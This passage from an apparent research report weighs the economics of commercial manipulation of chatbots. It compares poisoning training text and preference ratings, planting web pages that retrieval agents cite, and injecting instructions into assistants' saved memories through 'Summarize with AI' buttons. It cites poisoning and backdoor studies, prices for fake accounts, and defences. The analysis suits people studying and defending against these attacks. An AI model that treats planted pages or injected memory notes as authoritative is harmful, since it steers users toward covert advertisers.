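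They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When the comments made up 0.1% of the text, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. Only 2.6 points remained after ordinary instruction tuning on data without such comments. When the comments made up 0.001% of the text, 2.3 points remained after tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect through tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The researchers measured which of two prewritten sentences the model assigned a higher probability, and the effect on real recommendations could be even smaller.

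Even the lightest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used, which is far more than 250 documents. About 4% of comments posted on suitable pages would survive extraction and filtering, so the attacker would have to post around 260,000. With that many posted, thousands are almost certain to get through. The filtering therefore raises *C* more than it lowers *p*, unless the developer removes all comments from its training text.

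### Poisoned preference data since 2024

Much of the earlier research on preference tuning gave the attacker more power than a chatbot user has. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs of answers to public datasets of human preferences, which developers often use because collecting their own is expensive. The attacker both wrote the answers and marked which was better. With 1–5% of the data poisoned, an 11-billion-weight model learned to mention a target such as Coca-Cola or Shell in the desired tone, without a trigger, in 18 of 24 attempts. In ten of the twelve attempts to get favourable mentions, at least 95% of the model's answers contained one.

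Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that marketing teams have a strong incentive to do this. But people would soon notice a chatbot that brings up Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, so such a large *q* would come with a very small *D*. The attack also relied on poisoning both the answers that the model imitated and the separate model that scored its output. A clean scoring model rarely picked the promotional answers until they were in the majority. The researchers therefore recommend taking the two kinds of data from different sources, so that an attacker would have to get into both.

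In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran a similar attack on 22 models, using 3% poisoned data and a trigger sentence to try to make them mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. Average success ranged from under 1% to about 80% across models, and larger models were not reliably safer. An attacker who cannot test the target model in advance would have little idea how well the attack would work. The choice of trigger mattered just as much. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in about 6% more answers when the trigger was an ordinary question, and in over 90% more when it was an out-of-place phrase that no customer would type.

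Fu and colleagues also found that mentions grew exponentially with the share of poisoned data. On their fitted curve for Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the model mentions Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% when 1% of the data is poisoned, and 4.5% at 3%. Poisoning the first 1% of the data therefore adds only 0.19 percentage points, which seems to contradict their conclusion that even a little poison can change a model dramatically.

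Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report a much smaller figure in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* They made models give harmful answers by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, or about 212 examples. Their attacker had a trigger and could train a clean copy of the model to find the most influential examples. When they picked examples at random, they needed 4–5%. Without a trigger the attack was much harder, and they used 25% of the data even with the best examples. The most influential examples for one model were often useless for another, so an outsider could not simply find them on an open model and reuse them on ChatGPT.

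Later work by Souly and colleagues and by Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, so the 2024 percentages are a poor guide to how many an attacker would need in a large developer's data. Other results suggest that careful planning can reduce that number. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calculated the fewest preference labels an attacker would have to reverse to get a given result. In tests on artificial data, this was well below the number reversed in a simple attack when the dataset was large. However, the calculation assumes knowledge that an outsider would not have.

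In experiments from 2026, poisoning had mixed success in changing the answers models write. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models tuned on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new questions. The attack in *DPOison-VL* (2026) was more successful. With 8% of the data poisoned, a 2-billion-weight model that answers questions about images gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time on one task, and the effect persisted through more rounds of training on the same data.

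The largest of these models appear in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which tested an attack meant to make models of 4, 12 and 27 billion weights favour particular public figures. Each model trained on 10,000 examples written by another model. The attack shifted answers about more of the figures in the 27-billion-weight model than in the smaller ones, but the strength of the effect varied erratically. Graf and colleagues instead found that less of the poison survived in larger models, though all their models were much smaller than these and were then tuned on clean data. It is unclear which finding better predicts the effect on a leading commercial model, which is probably many times larger than any of those tested.

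### The price of accounts and ratings

Fake accounts are cheap. To open one, a buyer usually needs a phone number that can receive a verification code, and vendors sell these in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. These averages cover social networks, shops and other apps, so a chatbot account might cost more or less. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts with the first vendor, each working account would cost about $1.24 at the average American price.

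The labour of rating is harder to price. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks these markets, cites 2022–23 figures showing that €10 bought either 10,000 likes or 200 comments on social media. A false rating takes more work than a like, because someone has to ask a question and read the answer first, so the price of a comment, €0.05, is probably the better guide. Paying a person $5 an hour to do one rating a minute would cost a similar amount, about $0.08 per rating.

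The cost depends on how many ratings the attack needs, which nobody outside the developer can know. A low estimate uses the 5,000 poisoned ratings from Hillel and colleagues' largest run. If each account submits ten ratings, the attacker needs 500 accounts. At $0.26 an account and $0.08 a rating, the campaign costs about $530. For a higher estimate, if the developer collects ten million ratings in each update cycle and the attacker needs 1% of them, the attack takes 100,000 ratings from 10,000 accounts. That would cost about $10,600, most of the $12,000 return in the example.

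Neither estimate includes the cost of planning the campaign, which could easily double the total. Computing time is a smaller expense. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) estimates that choosing an effective set of poisoned examples for one small benchmark takes about 76 hours on a graphics processor, or perhaps $230 at $3 an hour. Choosing examples this way only helps an attacker who can measure how well different sets work, which is difficult with a chatbot that takes months to update.

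Costs for the web route vary even more. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The attack relied on the dataset being a list of links, whose contents could change after its makers had checked them. Posting 260,000 comments at €0.05 each would cost about €13,000 for a model trained on 52 billion tokens. A commercial model might train on 10 trillion, which would raise the cost to about €2.5 million if the attacker needed the same share of the text, but not if the same number of comments were enough. Graf and colleagues' results don't show which of these holds for brand preferences.

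### How defences change the calculation

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings count from each account, as Bursztein recommended after working on Gmail. If one rating counted per account instead of ten, the larger campaign would need 100,000 accounts and cost about $34,000. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a paper on shared knowledge bases edited by AI agents, proves more generally that with a limit per identity, an attacker's influence grows no faster than the number of fake identities. It also warns that a waiting period before new accounts gain influence does little to stop a patient attacker, who can open them early.

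A developer can make each account more expensive for an attacker by counting ratings only from accounts with a long, ordinary history. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop selling Google advertising accounts with established trust for £5 to €300. If a trusted chatbot account cost even $5, 10,000 of them would cost $50,000. Counting ratings only from people with a $20 subscription would raise that to $200,000, but it would also discard the honest ratings of everyone who uses the free version.

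Large numbers of accounts leave traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing helped to expose one campaign, and Anthropic says it identified the company behind each. A developer that spotted false ratings in the same way could discard them before training, which would lower *p*, and sue whoever was responsible, which would raise *E*. Even so, the accounts made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and one reselling network ran over 20,000 accounts at once, replacing those that Anthropic banned. An operation of that size could supply all the accounts in the larger estimate.

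Developers can also compare each new model with the previous one before releasing it. If the old chatbot recommended a certain mattress in 20% of relevant answers and the poisoned one does so in 25%, a standard statistical test would need about 1,100 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many is easy for one question, but a developer checking 10,000 questions at the usual 5% threshold would get around 500 false alarms from chance alone. Many real changes would also have innocent causes, such as the release of a good new mattress. The comparison works best for subjects that the developer already suspects someone will target.

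A fixed set of test questions has a similar weakness. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, poisoning hardly changed the models' scores on a short general-knowledge test, so a developer relying on such a test would have released them. A test for insecure code would probably have caught the coding attack. Fixed tests therefore lower *p* a great deal for attacks the developer has thought of but hardly at all for others, which pushes attackers towards obscure subjects where *N* is small.

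### Which inputs matter most

The payoff condition multiplies its inputs together, so doubling any one of them doubles the return. An input's importance therefore depends on how far it could plausibly move. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values from the $12,000 example. The low and high values are also assumptions.

| Input | Low value | Return | High value | Return |
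|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of survival | 0.02 | $1,200 | 0.6 | $36,000 |
| *q*, change in answers | 0.005 | $1,200 | 0.5 | $120,000 |
| *D*, months before removal | 0.25 | $1,000 | 12 | $48,000 |

The size of the change, *q*, has the widest range, and experiments support both ends. Poisoned models in *Best-of-Venom* gave the intended answer almost every time, while Graf and colleagues' largest model kept an advantage of less than three points after tuning. If *q* is 0.026, close to the second result, the expected return falls to about $6,200. That is less than the larger campaign would cost, but more than ten times the cost of the smaller one.

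The chance of survival, *p*, is the least certain input. In most of these experiments the researchers put the poison straight into the training data, so they did not measure whether it would have got past a developer's filters. Even if *p* were 1, the attacker in the example would earn only $60,000.

An attacker cannot raise *q* and *D* independently. If the chatbot suddenly recommended one mattress in half of its answers, users and competitors would notice. Suppose the developer fixed it within a week, about as long as OpenAI took to withdraw its sycophantic model. The expected return would be $10,000, less than from a change one-tenth the size that lasted three months. A sensible attacker would therefore aim for a small change and try to keep it hidden, even though the attacker would also find it harder to measure.

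Defences have little effect on the profit from each person who acts on the answer. If that profit were $4,000 instead of $40, the expected return would be $1.2 million. Even the campaign that needed 10,000 paid subscriptions would then be worth trying, provided the expected penalty were low enough.

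## Why change the weights when web pages and saved memories are easier to reach?

A poisoning campaign can be profitable and still be a poor choice. The mattress company does not care whether its recommendation comes from the chatbot's weights or from a web page the chatbot has just read, so it should choose the route with the higher return. Retrieval usually looks better because a planted page can start working within days, and the company can check the result by asking the chatbot a question. If retrieval gives most attackers what they want, few have a reason to spend months trying to change the weights.

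### A second test

To compare routes, let *V* be the net return of any one of them, meaning the left side of the payoff condition minus the right. Poisoning then has to pass a second test:

*V*(weights) > *V*(best alternative)

A company that can afford only one route can compare the return from poisoning the model with the return from an alternative, such as a planted page, a note in people's saved memories or ordinary advertising. A company that can afford both poisoning and planted pages should count only what poisoning would add to the return from the pages. That is less than the full return from poisoning, because the pages would have won some of the same customers anyway.

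### An invented concept on ten search tools

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily an ordinary person can get a page into AI answers. In March 2026, the researchers asked ten chatbots and search tools the same 120 questions. The tools included ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. The researchers then tried to open accounts and publish on 22 platforms behind frequently cited sites, and had little difficulty on 15.

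In April the researchers published 27 articles on nine such platforms. A third of the articles described an invented concept, a third argued for an opinion on a subject people already discuss, and a third promoted an invented product. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers, called markers, that showed when an answer had used the article. Within a week, eight of the ten tools had cited an article about the invented concept. (Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports four, counting only the English-web tools.) Once a tool had cited one of these articles, 62.9% of its later answers on the subject also cited one, and 32.2% contained a marker.

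The opinion and the product did much worse. Only three tools cited each. After the first citation, markers appeared in 3.5% of answers about the opinion and 4.7% of answers about the product. None of the four English-web tools cited the product at all. Liu and colleagues think existing web pages dilute new ones, though the three subjects also differed in other ways. The product result is the relevant one for the mattress company, because a chatbot asked what to buy will find plenty of pages about real mattresses.

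Nobody else had written about the invented concept, which made it easy to plant but also meant that nobody would ask about it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker could prompt people to ask. The attacker could claim on social media, for example, that every aircraft at a certain air show was red, and wait for curious people to ask a chatbot, which would find only the attacker's pages. This might work for a hoax, but it is an indirect way to sell an ordinary product such as a mattress.

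However, trying costs very little. Liu and colleagues paid $14 to a seller of generative engine optimization (GEO), the business of shaping online content so that AI systems mention or recommend something more often. Within 28 minutes of payment, the seller put 13 posts about an invented research topic on five Chinese platforms. An hour later, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. One purchase can't establish a success rate, but it shows that testing the method costs far less than the $530 to $10,600 estimated for a campaign of false ratings.

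The choice of site also mattered more than the amount of text. In all five matched comparisons, an article on an often-cited platform appeared in answers before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The most successful rarely cited platform needed 20 posts to appear in any answers, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had not appeared in any after a week.

### Thirteen words in a Reddit thread

An attacker can also use pages that already exist. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied AI agents that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents and found that the agents kept returning to the same few pages. This makes the agents easier to target, even though outsiders can't predict their exact searches.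 Sites where anyone can post supplied 17–23% of the pages retrieved, and most of those pages were on Reddit.

The researchers simulated the attack by altering search results before they reached the agent, so they posted nothing on the live web. For each topic, they took the public page that came up most often and added to its search summary about 13 words recommending a product or business that did not exist. One addition praised an imaginary Mexican restaurant in Austin, Texas. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports from those runs named the invented product or business. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named it. When the agents instead read whole Reddit threads, with a longer passage added at the end of up to three of them, the overall share was 18–31%.

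These rates are several times higher than Liu and colleagues found for their invented product, partly because the simulation assumed that a search engine had indexed the comment, that the comment appeared in the summary, and that no moderator had removed it. The manipulation was also less effective on some topics. The agents named an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30% of the reports for which they had retrieved the altered page, and they rarely retrieved the same public page twice for questions about weight-loss supplements.

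Zhang and colleagues could not attack commercial agents without publishing false claims that real people might find, so they counted how often the agents cited sites where anyone can post. Such sites made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% (3 of 748) of OpenAI's Deep Research's. This suggests that OpenAI's agent would be much harder to reach through these sites, although an agent can also use a page without citing it.

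Zhang and colleagues found that every defence had a drawback. A filter for unnatural text would have removed genuine comments, because the planted ones were more fluent. Ignoring every site where anyone can post stops the attack, and it lowered an automated quality score for one agent's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still consider excluding these sites a real loss, because the score is not very sensitive to the first-hand experience that people go to Reddit for. A developer willing to accept that loss could stop many retrieval attacks at once.

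### Google's spam rules reach AI answers

Google revised its written spam policy in May 2026 to make clear that its existing prohibitions apply to the AI-written answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The company added no new prohibitions, but its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate those answers. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or vanish from the results. Search Engine Journal's *Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope* (2026) gives buying citations as an example of what the policy covers, and reports that Google began rolling out a round of enforcement on 24 June.

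For a company with a reputable website, this raises the expected penalty *E*. A mattress seller that gets half its customers through Google risks much more by filling its own site with fake reviews than by paying a stranger to praise the mattress on Reddit. Google penalizes sites, and it can hardly remove Reddit from its results over one comment. Google also says in its policy that site owners are often unaware of spam their users post, and it exempts forums and comment sections from the rule against borrowing another site's reputation.

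Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* says that planted text reads like real advice and sits on pages the AI tools were going to read anyway. Google has not said how it will tell planted text from real advice, and learning to do so may take a long time. PPC Land reports that Google began acting against unnatural links at scale in 2012 and was still adding systems to detect them ten years later. Google's spam policy covers only its own search, so someone who wants to influence ChatGPT can ignore it unless the same pages need to rank on Google.

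AI companies can do more damage to a retrieval campaign, sometimes by accident. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, report figures from the analytics company Promptwatch showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations averaged 3.83% until early August 2026 and 0.52% by the middle of the month, a fall of 86%. Promptwatch also recorded a change in how ChatGPT searches at around the time the fall began, but Dejan's *Our OpenAI fanout data shows no rise in site* (2026) found no sign of it in nearly 200,000 searches. OpenAI has not explained the fall. Anyone who had spent the summer planting Reddit comments for ChatGPT to find would have lost most of the benefit within days.

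### What the mattress company would choose

These findings allow a rough comparison with the earlier example, in which poisoning had an expected return of $12,000. A planted page can affect the chatbot's answer only if the chatbot searches the web. *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, found that ChatGPT searched the web when answering 58% of questions comparing products or companies, so *N* falls from a million questions a month to 580,000. Liu and colleagues' product results suggest a 0.3 chance that the chatbot cites the page and a 4.7% change in answers if it does. With the same sales rate, profit and three-month duration as before, the expected return is about $9,800. If the company spends $100 a month on posts, its expected net return is about $9,500.

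Poisoning would leave the company about $11,500 if the campaign of false ratings cost $530, but only $1,400 if it cost $10,600. The cheaper campaign passes the second test by a small margin, and the more expensive one fails it badly. These figures ignore penalties and rest on guesses about an average chatbot. They also leave out an important advantage of retrieval. The company can spend in stages, as spammers did, by paying $14, checking for an effect, and trying another site if there is none.

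The company could also do both. If the planted pages already influence the answers to questions that trigger a search, poisoning adds only the other 42%, worth about $5,000, which would cover the cheap campaign but not the expensive one. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the weights also affect which retrieved pages the chatbot relies on.

### Weights, pages and memories compared

| | Weights | Retrieved pages | Saved memory |
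|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everyone who uses the model | People whose questions lead the chatbot to the page | One user |
| Delay | Hours at Cursor, months for most models | An hour to more than five days | Until the user's next conversation |
| Persistence | Until the developer retrains the model or restores an old one | Until the page goes or the chatbot stops using the site | Until someone deletes the note |
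| Visible to the user | No | Often, as a citation | Yes, if the user reads the saved notes |
| Measuring success | Difficult, even after the update | Easy, by asking and looking for the citation | Difficult, because the conversations are private |
| Removal | Slow and expensive | Quick, though traces can remain for days | Quick, one user at a time |

For most purposes, saved memories are less useful to an attacker than web pages or weights. The attacker has to get an instruction into each person's assistant separately, as some companies have done, so the work grows with the number of people reached. But saved memories have an advantage over the weights because they can keep influencing answers after the developer replaces the model.

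Removing a page doesn't always take effect immediately. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. At the end, Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept, probably from stored copies.

Changing the weights is attractive mainly because nobody can see the influence. If a chatbot cites a suspicious Reddit comment when it recommends a mattress, a competitor can report the comment and a moderator can delete it, but there is no comment to report or delete if the chatbot's weights make it favor that mattress.

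### When the chatbot does not look anything up

Planted pages have no effect on answers a chatbot gives without searching, and many of its answers are given that way. According to Search Engine Land (2026), ChatGPT relies on its training by default and searches when people ask for sources, when they ask about recent events, or when its confidence is low. Graphite cites an estimate from the data company Similarweb that only 7% of ChatGPT's answers in the United States carry citations. When Graphite forced ChatGPT to search on questions that normally never trigger a search, Graphite's measure of how often a brand appeared changed by 20 points on average, so answers from the weights evidently tend to mention different brands than answers based on the web.

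How often ChatGPT searches the web depends heavily on the question. cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study* (2026), a small test by a company that sells tracking data, put 50 commercial and 50 informational questions to ChatGPT in ten countries. ChatGPT used search in 86.5% of its answers to the commercial questions and 0.9% of its answers to the informational ones. Graphite's figure for comparison questions, 58%, is well below cloro's commercial figure. The rate also changes over time. MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT sessions with search ranged from 15% to 66.3% over 17 months and fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026.

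If cloro's pattern holds, the commercial case for poisoning is weaker, because a planted page would be enough to influence the answers to most questions that lead directly to a sale. The weights matter most for explanations of history, science or politics, where an attacker is more likely to want to change people's minds than to sell them something. Such an attacker may still be willing to pay, but the profit *m* in the payoff condition would have to stand for something other than money.

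Programming is probably the main commercial exception. A coding model asked to build a website has to choose a database, a payment service and dozens of smaller components, and it can make many of these choices from habit. The user may accept whatever it picks without asking for a comparison. A company whose database became the default would gain customers who stay for years, so its *m* could be thousands of dollars. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, false ratings taught a model to skip a security check, which suggests that coding habits are among the easier things to change this way. The company could still target pages instead, since coding models also read documentation and other people's code.

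The same reasoning applies to agents that act for people in other ways, such as booking a hotel or choosing a supplier. An attacker can use planted text to influence an agent that searches first, as Zhang and colleagues did, but has to change the weights to influence one that goes straight to a familiar company. The weights therefore become a less attractive target as developers make their agents search more often.

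Tone is even harder to influence through web pages. A government that wants a chatbot to sound slightly more sympathetic to that government's foreign policy would need to influence answers to thousands of questions, each of which might lead to different pages. Liu and colleagues counted 85 answers after the first citations, and their articles arguing for an opinion left markers in only three. But ratings can affect tone across all subjects, as OpenAI's short-lived sycophantic update showed.

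### Planted pages that become training data

The same page can influence both what a chatbot retrieves and what its weights learn, so the choice between pages and weights is less clear-cut than the second test implies. A company might plant a review on Reddit so that chatbots will find it this week. If a developer later collects the thread for training and the review survives the filters, it shifts the weights slightly, even though no one set out to change them. The company has already paid for the review, so this poisoning costs nothing extra, and any benefit from it would satisfy both tests.

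Planting a comment to influence what a chatbot retrieves could also change a model's weights because, as Klonick and DiResta describe, Reddit and Wikipedia feed both training and retrieval. Reddit has licensed its data to OpenAI and Google for a reported $60 million to $70 million each. The effect on the weights could also outlast the comment. A moderator who deletes the comment does not delete the copies that developers have already collected, and a chatbot that stops citing Reddit retains whatever its model learned from Reddit in training.

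The main obstacle is the amount of text needed. Liu and colleagues bought 13 forum posts. If these survived filtering as often as the website comments that Graf and colleagues studied, half a post would remain on average. The smallest dose Graf and colleagues tested was roughly 10,000 comments, so one company's GEO campaign is unlikely to change a model's opinion of mattresses. An industry that ran such campaigns for years might, though competing companies would partly cancel each other out. State-linked networks of websites are more likely to succeed because they publish much more text and all argue for the same side.

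The evidence that anyone has already manipulated a model's weights this way is suggestive at best. In one experiment, Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up a disease called bixonimania and described it in fake scientific papers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the text admits the whole paper is made up. NDTV's *Researchers invented a fake eye condition* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity still presented the disease as real, and that researchers in India cited the fake papers in a journal article. The chatbots could have found the disease through a search or learned about it in training. Their answers began to change after Osmanovic Thunström revealed the hoax, which fits search better, because a news story does not change a model's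 weights until the model is trained on it.

*The Ghost Couple* (2026) describes text that got into model weights without anyone intending manipulation. Anthropic's Claude often reuses certain names for invented people. Two of them, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, appear together on unrelated websites that used AI to write their pages. Another, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in models that developers had tuned on text written by Claude. So a repeated detail can pass from one model to others through training data, though in the Rodriguez case the developers had generated the text for training, and the models did not pick it up from the web.

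A direct test would need markers like those Liu and colleagues used, on pages that stay online until a developer has trained a new model. Researchers could then switch off search and ask the new model and an older one about the planted subject. If only the new model repeated the markers, training on those pages must have changed its weights.

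## Would companies do it to sell their products?

Companies have an obvious reason to want chatbots to recommend their products, and many already pay agencies to help with this. The agencies mostly target the pages that chatbots retrieve, but their work gives some idea of how much companies will spend to influence a chatbot and how much deception they will risk.

### What GEO agencies sell

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" and tested nine ways of rewriting a web page to make an AI system use it more. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results, had it write an answer with citations, and measured how much of the answer cited each page. Their main score counts the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives less weight to later sentences. In a five-sentence answer, a word in the first sentence counts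 just over twice as much as a word in the last.

According to the summary in *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026), adding citations, quotations or statistics raised a page's score by 30–40%, while keyword stuffing, an old search-engine trick, lowered it slightly. When the researchers added citations to all five pages, the fifth-ranked page's score rose by 115% and the top page's fell by 30%. The pages compete for space in one answer, so a page that gains space takes it from the others. A company whose competitors hire GEO agencies may therefore have to hire one too, just to keep its place. This could keep the agencies in business even if the competing companies gain nothing overall.

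Agencies rewrite their clients' pages, seek reviews and press coverage on other sites that chatbots often retrieve, and make sure the chatbots' software can read the client's site. To measure the results, software companies ask the chatbots a fixed set of questions and count how often the answers mention the client.

Most agencies charge a monthly fee. Faveron (2026), in *AEO and GEO Pricing Guide*, gives $2,000 to $10,000 for most mid-sized businesses (AEO, or answer engine optimization, is another name for GEO). For large companies, Digital Agency Network's *GEO Service Pricing* gives $8,000 to $15,000, and Moraru (2026), in *GEO Services Cost*, gives $10,000 to more than $50,000. These figures come from agencies and trade publications, which have some interest in making high fees look normal. Even so, three months at $5,000 a month costs $15,000, more than the estimated $530 to $10,600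 for a campaign of false ratings. A company that already pays for GEO could easily afford to try poisoning.

Investors expect the trade to grow. Profound, which sells software for tracking how often chatbots mention a brand, raised $96 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion (Fortune, *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million*, 2026). By September it had raised another $180 million at a valuation of $1.8 billion (Everything-PR, *Profound Valuation*, 2026). Valuations reflect hopes about future income more than what clients spend now, but a survey of more than 800 senior marketers by the research company Kantar also found them rapidly increasing their investment in AI assistants (Kitson, *Global report shows marketers ready to spend big on visibility*, 2026).

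Much of this work is honest. If the mattress company publishes accurate prices and clear descriptions, it helps the chatbot and the customer as well as itself. Paying someone to pose as a satisfied customer deceives both. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) similarly distinguishes rewriting a page to make it more visible from planting text that manipulates the model, such as hidden instructions. Many pages fall in between, because they are true but nobody would write them for a human reader. In a survey by the software vendor Typeface, 62% of more than 500 British and American marketing leaders said that brands trade content quality for AI citations (Rijo, 2026, *49% of marketers plan to deprioritize SEO, Typeface survey finds*).

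Deception may not work better than honest methods. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports experiments in which a system that rewrote pages to suit a model's preferences outperformed adversarial methods. The researchers were testing their own system, so they had some reason to want that result. If the result holds more widely, a company would have little reason to choose poisoning unless it worked better than alternatives such as honest GEO.

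### Hidden instructions from 31 companies

Some ordinary businesses have already gone well beyond honest GEO. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" to plant recommendations in the saved memories of people's AI assistants. Clicking a button opened the reader's own assistant and gave it a request written by the company. Along with the summary the reader expected, the request included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

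Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including one that sold security products. The companies came from 14 industries, including finance, health, law and recipe websites. In most of the published examples, the company asked the assistant to treat it as an authority, but the most aggressive prompts inserted whole passages of advertising.

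Microsoft says that every case involved a real business and none involved hackers or scammers. The companies made little effort to hide their involvement, since each prompt named the company that would benefit. They probably did not expect a penalty, or did not think of the practice as an attack. It also cost them almost nothing, because free tools supplied the code for the buttons. The tools' makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A website owner only had to install a plugin, which probably explains how the practice spread to so many unrelated industries.

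The study shows that these companies were willing to try, but it cannot show that they gained anything. Microsoft does not report how often the prompts worked, how many people clicked the buttons, or how many bought anything as a result. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. The number of companies is also uncertain, because the researchers looked only at links in email and would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites.

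None of this changed a model's weights. The companies chose a method that was free, worked immediately and needed no technical skill. Poisoning a model has none of those advantages, though they might still try it if somebody sold it as a plugin.

### Peptide sellers on Reddit

The best-documented commercial campaign on Reddit concerns peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Regulators have approved some as medicines, including insulin, but sellers also offer peptides that researchers have tested only in animals. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy to weekly threads. They told 404 Media that companies were secretly posting in the forum to influence chatbots' answers (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, June 2026).

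PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports how the moderators said it worked. Some companies paid people to recommend their products in comments. In more organised campaigns, an agency started a thread with a broad question that would draw many genuine replies, then worked its clients' names into the discussion. The accounts had built up a history of unrelated posts, which made them look like they belonged to ordinary members.

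The moderators later sent another example to 404 Media, which described it in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone posing as an ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. Once people had replied, the poster added a link to the app. The moderators believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the replies.

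The moderators inferred all this from patterns in the posts, and they may have mistaken some enthusiastic customers for paid posters. PPC Land also gives no evidence on whether the posts changed ChatGPT's or Google's answers. But at least one company, RedRover, does sell this service. It advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts" to improve its clients' standing in both search engines and AI answers.

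Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit has responded with its own AI tools. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) says that the site now removes nearly two million fake votes a day and has cut users' exposure to spam by 20%, which means users still see most of it. Because of this enforcement, a campaign on Reddit may need frequent new posts and accounts, which favours agencies that do this work all the time.

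### What sellers paid for fake reviews

Nobody has measured what these chatbot campaigns earn. The nearest precedent with good figures is the trade in fake Amazon reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products being promoted this way between October 2019 and June 2020. The reviewer bought the product, left five stars, and got a refund from the seller through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

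The seller's main cost was the product. If an item sells for $25, costs $15 to make, and is in a category where Amazon keeps 8% of the price, the seller earns $8 on each extra sale. To get a review, the seller gives away the item and pays about $4.40 in sales tax and fees to PayPal and Amazon, for a total of about $19.40. The review therefore pays for itself if it leads to 2.4 more sales. If the same item cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1. A shoddy product that is cheap to make can therefore gain more from fake reviews than a good one at the same price. These figures leave out the risk of punishment, and they show only how many extra sales a seller needed to break even, which some sellers may not have reached.

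A false chatbot rating would cost roughly $0.08 in labour, so these sellers were paying more than 200 times as much for each false review. But every shopper could read the review, and it started working as soon as the reviewer posted it.

Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. He and colleagues found trademark records for about 70% of the products, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China. Most of the products didn't have bad ratings either. Half had at least 4.5 stars when the researchers first saw sellers soliciting reviews for them.

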